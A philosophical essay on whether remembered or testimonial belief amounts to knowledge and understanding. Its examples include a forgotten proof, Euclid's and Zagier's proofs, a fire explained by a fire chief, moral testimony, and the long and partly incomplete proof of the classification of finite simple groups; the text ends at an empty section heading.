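Barnett (2015), in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, argues that memory in general does not work like taking the word of one's former self. This would count against comparing Eva with Frank on the grounds that both have taken somebody's word for the result, Frank by believing an author and Eva by believing a younger self she can no longer question.

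His main example is a detective who concludes from some clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. The detective later reports this to the chief of police without thinking about the clues. The chief has only the detective's word, so his belief is only as good as his reasons for trusting the detective. The detective still believes it because of the clues. Years later, having forgotten the whole case, the detective reads in his old diary that it was Plum. Now he is in the chief's position and has to decide how far to trust whoever wrote the entry.

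Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and John Pollock, have in effect treated all remembering like reading the diary. On this "diary model", a person's evidence is that they seem to remember something. They are justified in believing it only if they are also justified in thinking that their memory is faithful and their earlier judgement was sound.

Barnett's argument against the diary model compares two cases. In the first, Sherlock and Clouseau each tell you something. Sherlock has good reasons and Clouseau has bad ones, but you can't tell which of them to trust, so it would be irrational to believe only Sherlock. In the second, you formed one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad reasons. On Wednesday you recall both conclusions without going over the reasons, though you haven't forgotten them. You can rationally give up Tuesday's belief and keep Monday's,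 because you can still examine the reasons. The diary model can't account for this difference, since it treats reasons you aren't thinking about like unread pages. Barnett also finds it implausible that a person's reasons should change whenever their attention moves. When people are asked about a view they have held for years, they do not hold it because they seem to remember holding it.

This fits Carla, who can say that the first n odd numbers add up to n² without picturing the dots, though the dots are still her reason. It doesn't settle Eva's case. Barnett limits his argument to people who still have their reasons stored in memory, and he expects the diary model to help with cases of forgotten evidence. Eva differs from the detective opening his diary because she has kept her belief all along, but her proof is as inaccessible to her as his clues are to him. When she defends the theorem,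 her memory serves the same role as a note in her own handwriting. Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, would divide these cases differently, since he holds that a speaker can pass on reasons to a listener, much as people keep reasons in memory.

### Trusting an old proof or doing it again

A remembered theorem can be wrong because the person misremembers what they concluded, or because they concluded something false. This distinction gives a rough way to decide whether to rely on memory or redo the proof.

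Suppose Eva once proved a harder theorem in 100 steps, and that she makes a mistake at one step in every 200. Her chance of completing the proof without a mistake is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. As a student she then checked it twice, each time catching four out of five of the remaining mistakes. That leaves a mistake at one step in 5,000, so her finished proof had a 0.9998¹⁰⁰ chance of being sound, or about 98 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 98 per cent chance that she remembers the theorem as she proved it, without dropping a condition. Her memory then gives her about a 0.98 × 0.98, or 96 per cent, chance of being right, compared with 61 per cent for a fresh, unchecked attempt at the proof.

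With the same assumptions, the comparison for proofs of other lengths is as follows.

| Steps in the proof | Redo it once | Trust the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 97.6% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 96.1% |

Memory is more reliable than redoing the proof from five steps onwards, but only because Eva checked the old proof and would not check the new one. If she had gone through the old proof just once, her memory of a 100-step theorem would have a 0.98 × 0.61, or about 59 per cent, chance of being right, and redoing the proof would be slightly more reliable at any length. Redoing it would also be better if she had only a 60 per cent chance of remembering that theorem correctly.

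The figures are invented, and they rest on the assumption that slips occur at random and always ruin the result. In fact many slips are easy to repair, and a theorem can be true even if someone's proof of it is faulty. Eva can also compare a fresh proof with the theorem she remembers. If the results match, a slip is unlikely to have led her there by accident, and if they differ, she knows that she has to look for a mistake.

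Frank does well by the same arithmetic. His book repeated a theorem that mathematicians had been checking for more than two thousand years, so almost the only risk is that he misremembers it. Eva's work as a student gained her nothing in reliability, so any advantage she has over him must come from something else that she kept.

### Conclusion, plan and steps

The best-known proof of her theorem is in Euclid's *Elements*, from around 300 BC. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But some prime must divide it, because a number's smallest divisor other than 1 is always prime. If that divisor had a smaller divisor other than 1, the smaller one would divide the number too. So the list is missing a prime, and no finite list can contain them all.

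Eva still remembers the conclusion. The plan of the proof is to take any list of primes and construct a number that none of them divides, so that any prime that does divide it must be new. The steps are multiplying the primes, adding 1, checking the remainders and using the fact about smallest divisors. If Eva remembered the plan, she could probably find the steps again, and she might find different ones. Subtracting 1 works as well as adding it, unless 2 is the only prime on the list.

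If she remembered only "multiply and add 1", she would know one step of the proof but not its plan, and she could easily go wrong. Many people misremember the proof as showing that the new number is itself prime. This is true for 2, 3 and 5, which give 31, but 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Someone who knows the plan will see that the proof still works, because it needs only one prime missing from the list, and 59 and 509 are both missing.

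The plan is also useful for other theorems. Suppose Eva wants to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. This time she multiplies the primes on her list together, then multiplies the result by 4 and subtracts 1. The new number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. If every prime dividing it left a remainder of 1, their product would too. So at least one leaves a remainder of 3, and that prime cannot be on the list. Starting from 3, 7 and 11, she gets 923, which is 13 × 71, and 71 is a new prime of the right kind.

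Poincaré complained that people who merely verify a proof miss its plan, because they don't see in its steps "an intelligence constantly conscious of the end to be attained". Hamami and Morris turn this into a definition in *Understanding in Mathematics*. They quote a similar remark by Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mainly French mathematicians, that nobody has understood a proof without seeing what led to its particular chain of deductions "in preference to every other one".

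Their account borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. Someone who intends to build a house forms more specific intentions, such as digging the foundations, and breaks those down in turn. In a proof, each intention is to show one thing from another, and it is broken down until the inference can be made directly. The whole plan therefore forms a tree with the theorem at its root.

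One of Hamami and Morris's examples is the claim that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The plan is to show it for even n, then for odd n, and then infer it for all n. For even n, the prover writes n as 2k, and the sum becomes 2(2k² + 3k). For odd n, the prover writes n as 2k + 1, and it becomes 2(2k² + 5k + 2). According to Hamami and Morris, a reader understands this proof if she has been able to reconstruct its tree of intentions and to reproduce the reasoning that leads from each intention to the more specific ones below it. A reader might recover the tree without the reasoning, by noticing that the proof splits into two cases without knowing why. The reason for the split is that once we know whether n is even, we know whether n² and 3n are.

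Taken literally, "has been able to" would mean that Eva understands Euclid's proof for the rest of her life, since she reconstructed its plan as a student. Hamami and Morris have in mind someone with a written proof in front of her, and the obvious amendment is that she must still be able to reconstruct the plan. But it matters whether she may look at the text. If she may, she would probably see the plan again quickly, and Frank might too, after more work. Otherwise, she must remember the plan or be able to think of it again.

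Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities, which makes it easier to describe someone who has lost part of a proof. In *Beyond World Models*, a paper on whether AI systems understand, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) pick out three abilities from his earlier work: outlining a proof, separating its key points from the routine ones, and explaining why certain steps are natural. Eva may be unable to outline Euclid's proof today but still be able to say, when she sees it, that the added 1 is the clever part. Her understanding may therefore fade gradually, without ending at any single moment.

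Avigad also connects understanding with reliability. Mathematicians could in principle write out a proof in a formal logical language, but it might be enormously long, and one error would invalidate it. He thinks they become confident in a proof by understanding it, not by checking it this way. This is another reason to distrust the table, which rests on the assumption that all slips are equally easy to miss. Someone who forgets to add 1 to the product in Euclid's proof, but knows what the resulting number is for, will notice at once that every prime on the list divides it.

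### Easy to check and hard to understand

A written proof can be complete without including the plan behind it. In 1990 the mathematician Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime with a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares, as 5 and 13 are. Gupta and Pruthi use it to show that a person can check a proof and still understand little of it.

For a prime p of this kind, the proof considers all the triples of positive whole numbers x, y and z for which x² + 4yz = p. For 13, the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z pairs each triple with a different one, unless y equals z, in which case p is x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares. So it is enough to show that the number of triples is odd, because then they cannot all be paired and at least one must have y equal to z.

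To show that the number is odd, Zagier gives a second rule for rearranging the triples:

```
(x, y, z) becomes

(x + 2z, z, y − x − z)      if x is less than y − z
(2y − x, y, x − y + z)      if x is between y − z and 2y
(x − 2y, x − y + z, y)      if x is more than 2y
```

Applying this rule twice returns the original triple, so it also pairs the triples, except any it leaves unchanged. The top and bottom lines always change x, and the middle line leaves a triple unchanged only when x equals y. In that case p = x(x + 4z), and since p is prime, x must be 1. This gives exactly one unchanged triple, so the number of triples is odd. For 13, the rule exchanges (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged, while swapping y and z leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

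Anyone with school algebra can check all this in an hour or so and still have no idea where the rule came from. By Hamami and Morris's standard, the tree is easy to recover, since the rule is there to show that the number of triples is odd. But few readers could reproduce the reasoning that led to this particular rule.

There is a picture behind it. A square of side x with four rectangles around it, each y by z, has an area of x² + 4yz. In this figure for 13, each digit stands for a small square:

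```
  4
  4 1 1 1
  4 0 2
3 3 3 2
      2
```

One can see the figure as a single square, marked 0, with four strips of three around it, which is the triple (1, 3, 1), or as a three-by-three square with four single squares attached, which is (3, 1, 1). Zagier's rule switches between these two ways of seeing such a figure. It leaves the triple (1, 1, 3) unchanged. That triple is a plain cross, which can be seen in only one way. Someone who memorized the three lines of algebra would probably forget them within weeks, but someone who had seen the figures would have a fair chance of working the lines out again.

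### Knowing as being able to prove

If what matters is whether a person could produce the proof now, one might define knowing a theorem that way. The philosophers Benedikt Löwe and Thomas Müller propose that someone knows a theorem when their current mathematical skills are enough to produce the kind of proof the context demands. A colleague over lunch may want only the main idea, while an examiner wants every step. If Eva can recover Euclid's plan but gets stuck on the fact about smallest divisors, then on their account she knows the theorem when talking to the colleague but not when taking the exam.

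This explains why mathematicians do not usually think they have lost a theorem when they forget its proof. They expect to work out a proof again, though perhaps not the same one. It also removes the puzzle about Eva's past, because what she proved twenty years ago matters only through the skills it left her. Burge would count her as justified even if she had lost every mathematical skill she ever had. Löwe and Müller would say that she no longer knows the theorem in any context that calls for a proof.

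As an account of knowledge in general, the proposal demands too much. Frank knows that there are infinitely many primes in the same way that he knows the date of a battle, and nobody expects him to reconstruct the evidence for the date. The proposal is more plausible as an account of what mathematicians expect from one another when one of them claims to know a theorem in their own field. Even then, they don't always want a proof. McGrath notes that if someone questions a step whose proof he has forgotten, he will answer that he proved it last week. Whether that is good enough depends on who is asking and what they plan to do with the answer.

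## The cause of a house fire, learned from someone else

Eva forgot her reason for believing a theorem, and Frank never had one. Other people can give the reason for something, but only because somebody told them. Philosophers usually discuss this with an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which a family comes home to find their house has burned down. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, retells it with himself as the father. His young son asks the fire chief what caused the fire, the chief says it was faulty wiring, and the boy believes him.

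The boy can see that the house has burned down, and he seems to know why, because a reliable person told him in words he can follow. Pritchard thinks the boy still doesn't understand why, since he has "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire".

The chief does have one. Suppose a wire had worked loose from its screw behind a socket, so the current had to pass through a poor contact with a resistance of 1 ohm. The heat produced there, in watts, is the resistance multiplied by the square of the current. An electric heater drawing 10 amps would produce 100 watts at that contact, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb, in a spot the size of a screw head with dry timber behind it. An ordinary circuit breaker would not have cut the power, because it trips when the current is too high, and this current was normal.

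### Six abilities

Alison Hills built a theory around cases like this in *Understanding Why* (2016). On her account, someone who understands why p, where q is the reason, believes that p and that q is why p, and also has six abilities, which she calls "cognitive control". Morita (2024) quotes her list of the six in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. The boy and the chief compare as follows.

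| Ability | The boy | The chief |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Only as far as "the wires were bad and that started a fire" | Can follow a colleague's technical report |
| 2. Explain why p in one's own words | Can say "broken" instead of "faulty" | Can describe the loose wire, the heat and the timber |
| 3. Conclude from q that p, or probably p | No, unless someone has told him that bad wires start fires | Yes, given the current and what lay behind the socket |
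| 4. Draw the right conclusion from a similar cause | Has to guess about a worn cable under a rug | Expects the worn part to overheat too |
| 5. Given p, supply q | Yes, by remembering what the chief said | Yes, and could find it from the burn marks |
| 6. Given something similar to p, supply its cause | Would probably say "faulty wiring" again | Looks for evidence, and may find a candle |

The boy does best on the fifth ability, and only because he remembers the answer. The third is essentially the ability to reconstruct the result. The chief starts from the wiring and reasons to the fire, as Carla starts from the borders of dots and reasons to n². David's problem about the even numbers calls for something like the fourth. People need the fifth when they have forgotten the reason and must find it again.

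Causes rarely guarantee their effects the way a proof guarantees a theorem, which is a problem for the third ability. Most loose wires never burn a house down, so anyone who heard only about the wire should not conclude that the house probably burned. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon used a similar case, which Grimm (2005) discusses in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*. Brown-eyed parents sometimes have a blue-eyed child. On the simple textbook account, the chance is one in four if both parents carry the gene for blue eyes, so anyone who reasoned from the parents' genes would predict brown eyes and be wrong. Yet Salmon thought that we understand the blue eyes just as well as we would have understood brown ones. Hills could instead ask that a person be able to say how q made p possible and roughly how likely p was, which the chief can do and the boy still can't.

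### Is it only more knowledge?

Hills concludes that understanding why is more than knowing why. The opposing view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is that understanding takes "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes", as Peter Lipton put it. Its defenders disagree about the boy's case.

Paulina Sliwa at first equated understanding why with knowing why, so the boy would understand the fire simply because he knows what caused it. *Is Understanding Reducible?* points out that an experienced electrician who worked out the cause would plainly understand it better, although both know it. Sliwa's later work treats understanding as a body of connected knowledge. The chief also knows how wires come loose and why poor contacts heat up, and the boy knows neither. Kareem Khalifa holds a similar view about science. He accepts that understanding involves abilities, but thinks a good theory of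 how people know explanations already covers them.

Emily Sullivan and Xingming Hu argue that knowledge requires the same sort of abilities. In Sullivan's example, old 9-volt batteries in a cardboard box start a basement fire. The fire marshal tells the owner, who tells their young daughter. Sullivan argues that anyone who really knows that these batteries caused the fire could also work out that AA batteries would not have. Knowing a fact already takes skill in drawing conclusions, as when a good detective decides which witnesses to believe, and Sullivan thinks the abilities on Hills's list are of the same kind.

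Morita replies that Sullivan has confused the abilities people use to get knowledge with those they gain by understanding. A student reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (slightly negative on one side and slightly positive on the other) because they are shaped like pyramids. She has good reasons to trust the book, so she knows this. But judging a textbook is a different skill from working out whether a molecule is polar. If she understood the explanation, she could work out that water molecules, which are bent, are polar too. She could also see why carbon dioxide molecules aren't. Their three atoms lie in a straight line, and the oxygen atoms at the two ends pull the electrons equally hard in opposite directions.

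In the same way, the daughter can be right to trust what she hears without realizing that taping over the tops of the batteries might have prevented the fire. A 9-volt battery has both terminals on top, where a stray piece of metal can connect them, whereas an AA battery has one at each end.

Hu's example is harder to answer. A child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but she can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu says the child does not know that her push moved the car, which seems right. To know what caused something, he argues, a person must be able to rule out some other candidates, such as the child's humming. But anyone who can rule out the humming can say that the car would have moved without it. So anyone who knows a cause can answer some "What if?" questions.

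Morita agrees that the child needs this ability, but thinks she must have it beforehand. It comes from having the idea of a cause, without which she could not know any causal fact. She learns nothing from it about how pushing makes a car move. Hu does not claim that knowing a cause is enough for a sophisticated understanding.

Grimm defends the traditional view by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause. Someone who takes a friend's word that 207 and 86 make 293, and that the answer could not be anything else, knows a necessary truth without seeing that it must be so. The boy might accept the chief's sentence in the same way, or he might see that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound. In the second case, Grimm credits him with some understanding, of the same kind as the chief's but less of it. Similarly, a cook who knows that the onions are making her eyes water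 understands something, though less than a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds they release. If the cook's ignorance of the chemistry meant she understood nothing, the chemist might understand nothing either, because there is always some deeper physics to ask for. Grimm suspects that the first way of knowing a cause may be impossible, since a boy who did not see that the fire depended on the wires would only be repeating words.

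Grimm seems right that the boy has grasped something, but it is very little, and none of it is specific to wiring. If the chief had blamed the plumbing, the boy would have reasoned the same way and would now believe that sound pipes would have saved the house.

The harder question is whether the chief's extra abilities are just more knowledge. Suppose someone taught the boy that poor contacts resist the current, that this produces heat, and that hot timber can catch fire. He might believe all three and never put them together. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument, and accepts that if they are true the conclusion is true, but still declines to draw the conclusion. Giving the tortoise another premise never helps. Defenders of the knowledge view, such as Christoph Kelp, therefore require a person's knowledge to be well connected. But someone with well-connected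 knowledge can reason from one piece of it to another, which is more or less the ability Hills requires.

### Better and worse understanding

Both sides agree that understanding comes in degrees, but they disagree about what increases it. If understanding consists of abilities, people understand better as they become able to explain and predict more, so practice could help someone who learned no new facts. If it consists of knowledge, it can directly improve only when people gain knowledge or connect what they know better, and directly worsen only when they lose knowledge or those connections.

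*Is Understanding Reducible?* begins its argument against the knowledge view from those predictions. It recommends comparing two people, because the standard for "understands" varies with the setting. A school pupil may count as understanding climate change in class but not at an academic conference, whereas a scientist understands it better than the pupil in either place. In one example, a historian's understanding of the fall of the Roman Empire draws on a vast number of beliefs, some inferred and others taken from sources of varying quality. It is hard to accept that all of these beliefs amount to knowledge, or that the ones that fall short add nothing to her understanding.

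Suppose an unreliable man in a pub tells a trainee firefighter that loose screws behind sockets start a lot of fires. He happens to be right, she believes him, and she can now explain fires that used to puzzle her. On the knowledge view, she understands them no better until she confirms what he said. Hills can say that she already understands them better, which seems more natural. Someone who holds the knowledge view might answer, drawing on Kelp, that a true belief brings her closer to the complete knowledge that would be perfect understanding. This answer allows that she understands the fires better, but it gives up the idea that understanding consists entirely of what a person knows.

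Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, starts instead from what people use the word "understanding" for. He suggests that we say someone understands why something happened mainly to pick out a person who can explain it. Neighbours with the same wiring would want to talk to the chief, because the boy could give them only one sentence. That sentence is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a cigarette was to blame.

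### What words can pass on

Burnyeat thought that people normally pass on knowledge by saying what they know, but do not normally pass on understanding by saying what they understand. *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?* (Malfatti 2021) quotes Linda Zagzebski's version of this view, that a good teacher can "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student will acquire it. Hills's account gives a reason for this, since it holds that understanding involves an ability, and a speaker cannot pass on an ability just by telling someone something.

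Kenneth Boyd and Sliwa, among others, think that testimony can transmit understanding, and everyday explanations seem to support this. If a colleague arrives an hour late and blames the traffic, her coworkers understand at once why she is late. They have all sat in traffic, and they can see that she would have been on time if she had left earlier or taken the train. The chief's sentence would likewise let an electrician understand why the house burned, but it does little for the boy because he knows so little about wires.

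The listener's background beliefs can be wrong as well as incomplete. In the 2005 work, Grimm points out that astrologers and alchemists also seemed to see how things were connected. He thinks our capacity to grasp connections works well only when it has good beliefs to draw on. A boy who imagines electricity as a liquid might hear "faulty wiring" and picture liquid leaking from the wires.

Suppose the chief has ten minutes. He explains that a wire gets hot when something impedes the current, touches a battery to a pad of steel wool to show the boy the strands glowing, and asks what would happen if there were wood next to them. By the end the boy may be able to answer questions that nobody has answered for him. He is then like Ben, who followed a proof that his friend had chosen. Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that works mainly through deference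 from cooperative testimony, and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. The chief's explanation would presumably count as cooperative.

Zagzebski could say that the boy did the last part himself, but listeners have to contribute something to make sense of any sentence they hear. Even to learn that the wiring was faulty, the boy had to know the words, have the idea of a cause and see no reason to distrust the chief. Passing on understanding seems to differ from passing on knowledge in how much the listener has to contribute, and in the traffic example there is hardly any difference.

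### Whose achievement is it?

We can count the boy as knowing why the house burned down without treating this as his achievement. Some philosophers have linked the two, holding that people know something when they are right because of their own abilities and so deserve credit for being right. Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is Morris, who gets off a train in Chicago, asks the first adult he sees for the way to the Sears Tower, and receives perfect directions. Morris now knows the way, but he is right mostly because of the stranger. Lackey argues that if choosing a passer-by is enough to earn credit, then people who are right partly by luck, and so don't know, will often earn it too. If it is not enough, the view wrongly implies that Morris does not know the way.

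Pritchard accepts that knowledge can be this easy to gain but thinks that understanding cannot. As Carter and Gordon explain in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, he holds that understanding why always involves a strong cognitive achievement, and that this gives it a special value that knowledge lacks. For him, a strong achievement is a success that comes from ability and either overcomes a serious obstacle or takes a good deal of skill. The chief's diagnosis meets this standard. But the cook with the onions overcame no obstacle, and neither did someone who sees a knee knock a café table and understands why the coffee spilled. So "always" seems too strong, even if understanding difficult subjects fits his description.

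Malfatti objects that understanding, like knowledge, can be a joint achievement. She describes different ways one person can depend on another. At an airport, a stranger mentions a gate change, and the traveller reads it on the screen and no longer needs the stranger's word. At a theatre, a pillar hides part of the stage and a neighbour whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona. The listener continues to depend on the neighbour, whose word is their only reason to believe it. In another case, Sherlock Holmes tells Watson that a murdered woman had travelled from Cardiff, and when Watson asks how he knows, Holmes points to her damp coat. Watson could see the coat himself, but he needed Holmes to point out that it was evidence.

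Malfatti thinks people depend on one another in all these ways for understanding too. She compares understanding to Italy's late goal against Germany at the 2006 World Cup, which Fabio Grosso scored from a superb pass by Andrea Pirlo. On the view she opposes, understanding is like a winning shot by Roger Federer, who doesn't share the credit with the coaches in the stands.

Her opponents can accept the airport case, since Zagzebski's teacher also puts a student in a position to see something for themselves. The theatre case is more contentious because it suggests that someone could understand a thing on the basis of another person's reasons. That sounds wrong for a whole explanation, since the boy does not come to understand the fire just because the chief does. But the chief relies on other people's reasons for parts of his own explanation. He has probably never measured the temperature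 at which timber catches fire, and his understanding would suffer if the people who measured it had got it wrong.

### Luck, and understanding without justification

Suppose the street is full of people dressed as fire officers on their way to a party, any of whom would have made up an answer, and the father happens to ask the one real officer. Many philosophers would say he does not know that the wiring caused the fire, because he could so easily have asked someone else. Pritchard thinks the father can still understand why the house burned down. But if the father had asked a partygoer who guessed right, Pritchard would say that the father neither knew nor understood.

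Grimm also discusses an example from Jonathan Kvanvig, in which a reader in a room of falsified history books picks the only accurate one. The reader learns that the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America because of their superior horsemanship, and sees how this fits with the rest of the history. Kvanvig thinks the reader has understanding but was too lucky to have knowledge. In the 2005 work, Grimm disagrees, arguing that understanding requires a secure hold on the connection a person grasps, much as knowledge requires a secure hold on a fact.

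Morita argues that these cases divide people because we judge whether someone knows something by how they came to believe it, but whether they understand it by what they can now do. If that is right, Pritchard's middle position is hard to maintain, because an electrician who heard the partygoer's lucky guess could explain the fire just as well as one who heard the same thing from the officer.

Dellsén, in *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, argues that people can understand things they are not justified in believing. In his example, Alice has failed every assignment at school this year. She meets geometry for the first time, has a gift for it, and proves Pythagoras' theorem without a teacher or a book. To her, this attempt seems no different from her others, which all went wrong. She therefore has good reason to expect that this proof is wrong too, and is not justified in believing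 the theorem. Dellsén thinks she clearly understands it anyway, and would even if she didn't believe it.

His other case is a retired mechanic, Bernie, who reads in the newspaper that a con man is coming to town and that nobody should believe a word he says. The next day the con man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house. He accurately describes what the car did, and Bernie works out that the timing belt has broken. The method in both cases is to find evidence that undermines the person's belief but plays no part in the explanation, such as Alice's marks in the case of the proof or the con man's dishonesty in the case of the engine.

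One could object that Alice's proof does justify her belief and that her school record merely cancels the justification. Dellsén answers that she would then have no justification, yet she still understands. Another objection is that her gift makes her reliable, and some theories require nothing more for justification. Dellsén replies that the example doesn't need the gift. Alice could have found the proof by luck and be unable to find any others, and she would still understand it if she saw how each step followed from the ones before. But then she might fail when someone changed the problem, so she would lack some of the abilities that Hills requires. Dellsén's reply works better if seeing how one proof goes is enough for understanding.

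Bernie's case is less convincing. Until he opens the bonnet, it seems more accurate to say that, if the con man is telling the truth, Bernie understands what is wrong with the car. Alice's understanding doesn't depend on a condition like this, because her proof does not rest on anyone's word. But she may understand the theorem perfectly and still give nobody, including herself, a reason to believe it. A teacher who knew only her marks would have to go through the proof to find one.

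### Being told what is right

Most people are happy to take a fire chief's word about wiring, but many would hesitate to settle a moral question that way. Hills gives an example that closely matches the fire. Suppose eating meat is wrong because of the suffering modern farming causes, and a man believes both the claim and the reason for it on the word of someone he has good grounds to trust. He may well know both. But if someone asks him about fish, or about animals that farmers treat well, he may have nothing to say.

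So far he is no worse off than the boy, and it is not obvious why his case should be more troubling. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several explanations. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Perhaps people should make moral judgements from their own understanding, or perhaps relying on others damages their character. Andow, in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, investigated ordinary people's intuitions and confirmed that they think differently about testimony on moral matters and testimony on matters of fact. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* sets out the resulting puzzle. If moral judgements are beliefs, they should respond to good testimony as other beliefs do, yet it seems they should not.

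*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, accepts that testimony gives at best moral knowledge, not moral understanding. Relying on testimony may therefore be less than ideal, but it doesn't follow that doing so is bad, or that anyone would understand more by ignoring reliable advice. That seems right, since the boy wouldn't understand the fire any better if he had refused to listen to the chief.

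The moral case, however, has a further problem. A man who gives up meat only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reason that makes it right. Boyd's paper connects this with Kant's idea that morality requires people to act from duty and not merely in line with it. The fire case doesn't raise this problem, because nobody expects the boy to act on the fact that loose contacts overheat.

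Sliwa disputes Hills's account in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, arguing that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's focus on following and giving explanations leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. For example, a woman who has nursed a dying parent may see straight away what a friend in the same situation needs, but be unable to explain how she can tell.

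Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes someone with the opposite problem. A hedge fund manager plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise the price. He can explain in detail that this would be wrong because he could never justify it to the patients who could no longer afford the drug. But he doesn't see this as any reason not to do it. He might have every ability on Hills's list and still, Dishaw argues, fail to understand how the wrongness of an act bears on what to do. Dishaw compares him with a manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price and then gives in to greed. Unlike the greedy manager, the first one never reaches that conclusion, so he doesn't seem to be someone who understands and simply doesn't care.

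Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, advises philosophers to stop defending their accounts of moral understanding by arguing over whether testimony can transmit it. The advice seems sound, because each side's answer tends to follow from its account. If moral understanding is a set of abilities, as in Hills's account, no single sentence can transmit it, but if it is a body of connected knowledge, a long enough conversation might.

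## A theorem that mathematicians use without having checked its proof

Mathematicians often take one another's word, even in subjects they know well. Suppose Grace, a specialist in finite groups, ends a proof with "by the classification of finite simple groups". The proof of that theorem fills well over 10,000 journal pages, written by about a hundred people. Grace has read a small part of it, and the referee of her paper has probably read no more.

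### The list

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations in which doing any two in succession gives an operation in the collection, and each operation can be undone by one in the collection. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Each rotation rearranges the three lines joining the centres of opposite faces in one of six possible ways. Four of the rotations (the three half-turns about those lines and the one that does nothing) keep every line where it is. The group therefore breaks down into a group of four and a group of six, much as 24 is 4 × 6, and each of those breaks down further.

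Mathematicians call a group simple if it does not break down like this. The rotations of any regular polygon with a prime number of sides form a simple group, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon. So do the 60 rotations of a regular twenty-sided die, although 60 is not prime. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, and always into the same ones, which is why Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, compares them to prime numbers.

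According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group is on a known list. The list contains the groups with a prime number of elements, such as the rotations of a regular pentagon, and the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps. It also includes sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", which mathematicians construct from finite number systems, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

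Mathematicians can prove things about all finite groups by going through the complete list of finite simple groups. *Finite groups that are the product of every pair of non-conjugate maximal subgroups are soluble* (2026) is a recent example. A group is soluble if it breaks down entirely into groups with a prime number of elements, so one step of the proof has to exclude all the other simple groups. It uses separate arguments for the alternating groups, the various families of Lie type and the sporadic groups. If there were a twenty-seventh sporadic group, that step would be incomplete, and a reader could check every line of the paper without noticing.

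### The missing part

Nobody is quite sure how long the proof is. Daniel Gorenstein, the closest thing the project had to a manager, predicted at least 5,000 journal pages in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (1978), presented at a congress in Helsinki. In 1994 the first volume of a rewritten proof put the original at between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, and the University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives about 20,000, in more than 500 articles. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, take the vagueness of Gorenstein's own estimates as a sign that even he did not have the whole proof in view.

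Gorenstein announced that mathematicians had completed the proof in February 1981, but they had not finished the case of the quasithin groups, which are roughly those that resemble small groups of Lie type over number systems whose size is a power of 2. Geoff Mason had announced a classification of them in about 1980 but never published it, and the only record was a manuscript that Ronan, in *The Classification*, puts at 800 pages.

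Aschbacher (1998) explains in *Quasithin Groups* that the problem took so long to come to light because Mason had distributed the manuscript slowly, a section at a time, and only a few people had copies. When specialists realised that it was incomplete, Aschbacher wrote a continuation that began where Mason had stopped and assumed Mason's results. But lemmas seemed to be missing from the earlier part too. Aschbacher thought that Mason could have turned the manuscript into a proof with enough work, but Mason had moved on to another subject. According to a second 1998 paper, also titled *Quasithin Groups*, Aschbacher and Stephen Smith began a new classification in January 1996. They published it in 2004, in two volumes with 1,221 pages.

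By then people had been using the theorem for more than twenty years. In an extract in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher says that researchers had solved almost every important problem about finite groups left over from the 1970s, usually by reducing it to a question about the groups on the list. Aschbacher and Smith found no new simple groups, so the list was correct, but mathematicians had been citing the theorem before its proof was complete.

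Harada and Solomon later supplied another omitted case, which Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention in *FormaTheoria*. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a computer-checked version of the whole proof, and its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a key component of the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it in a different way.

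### Who knows it?

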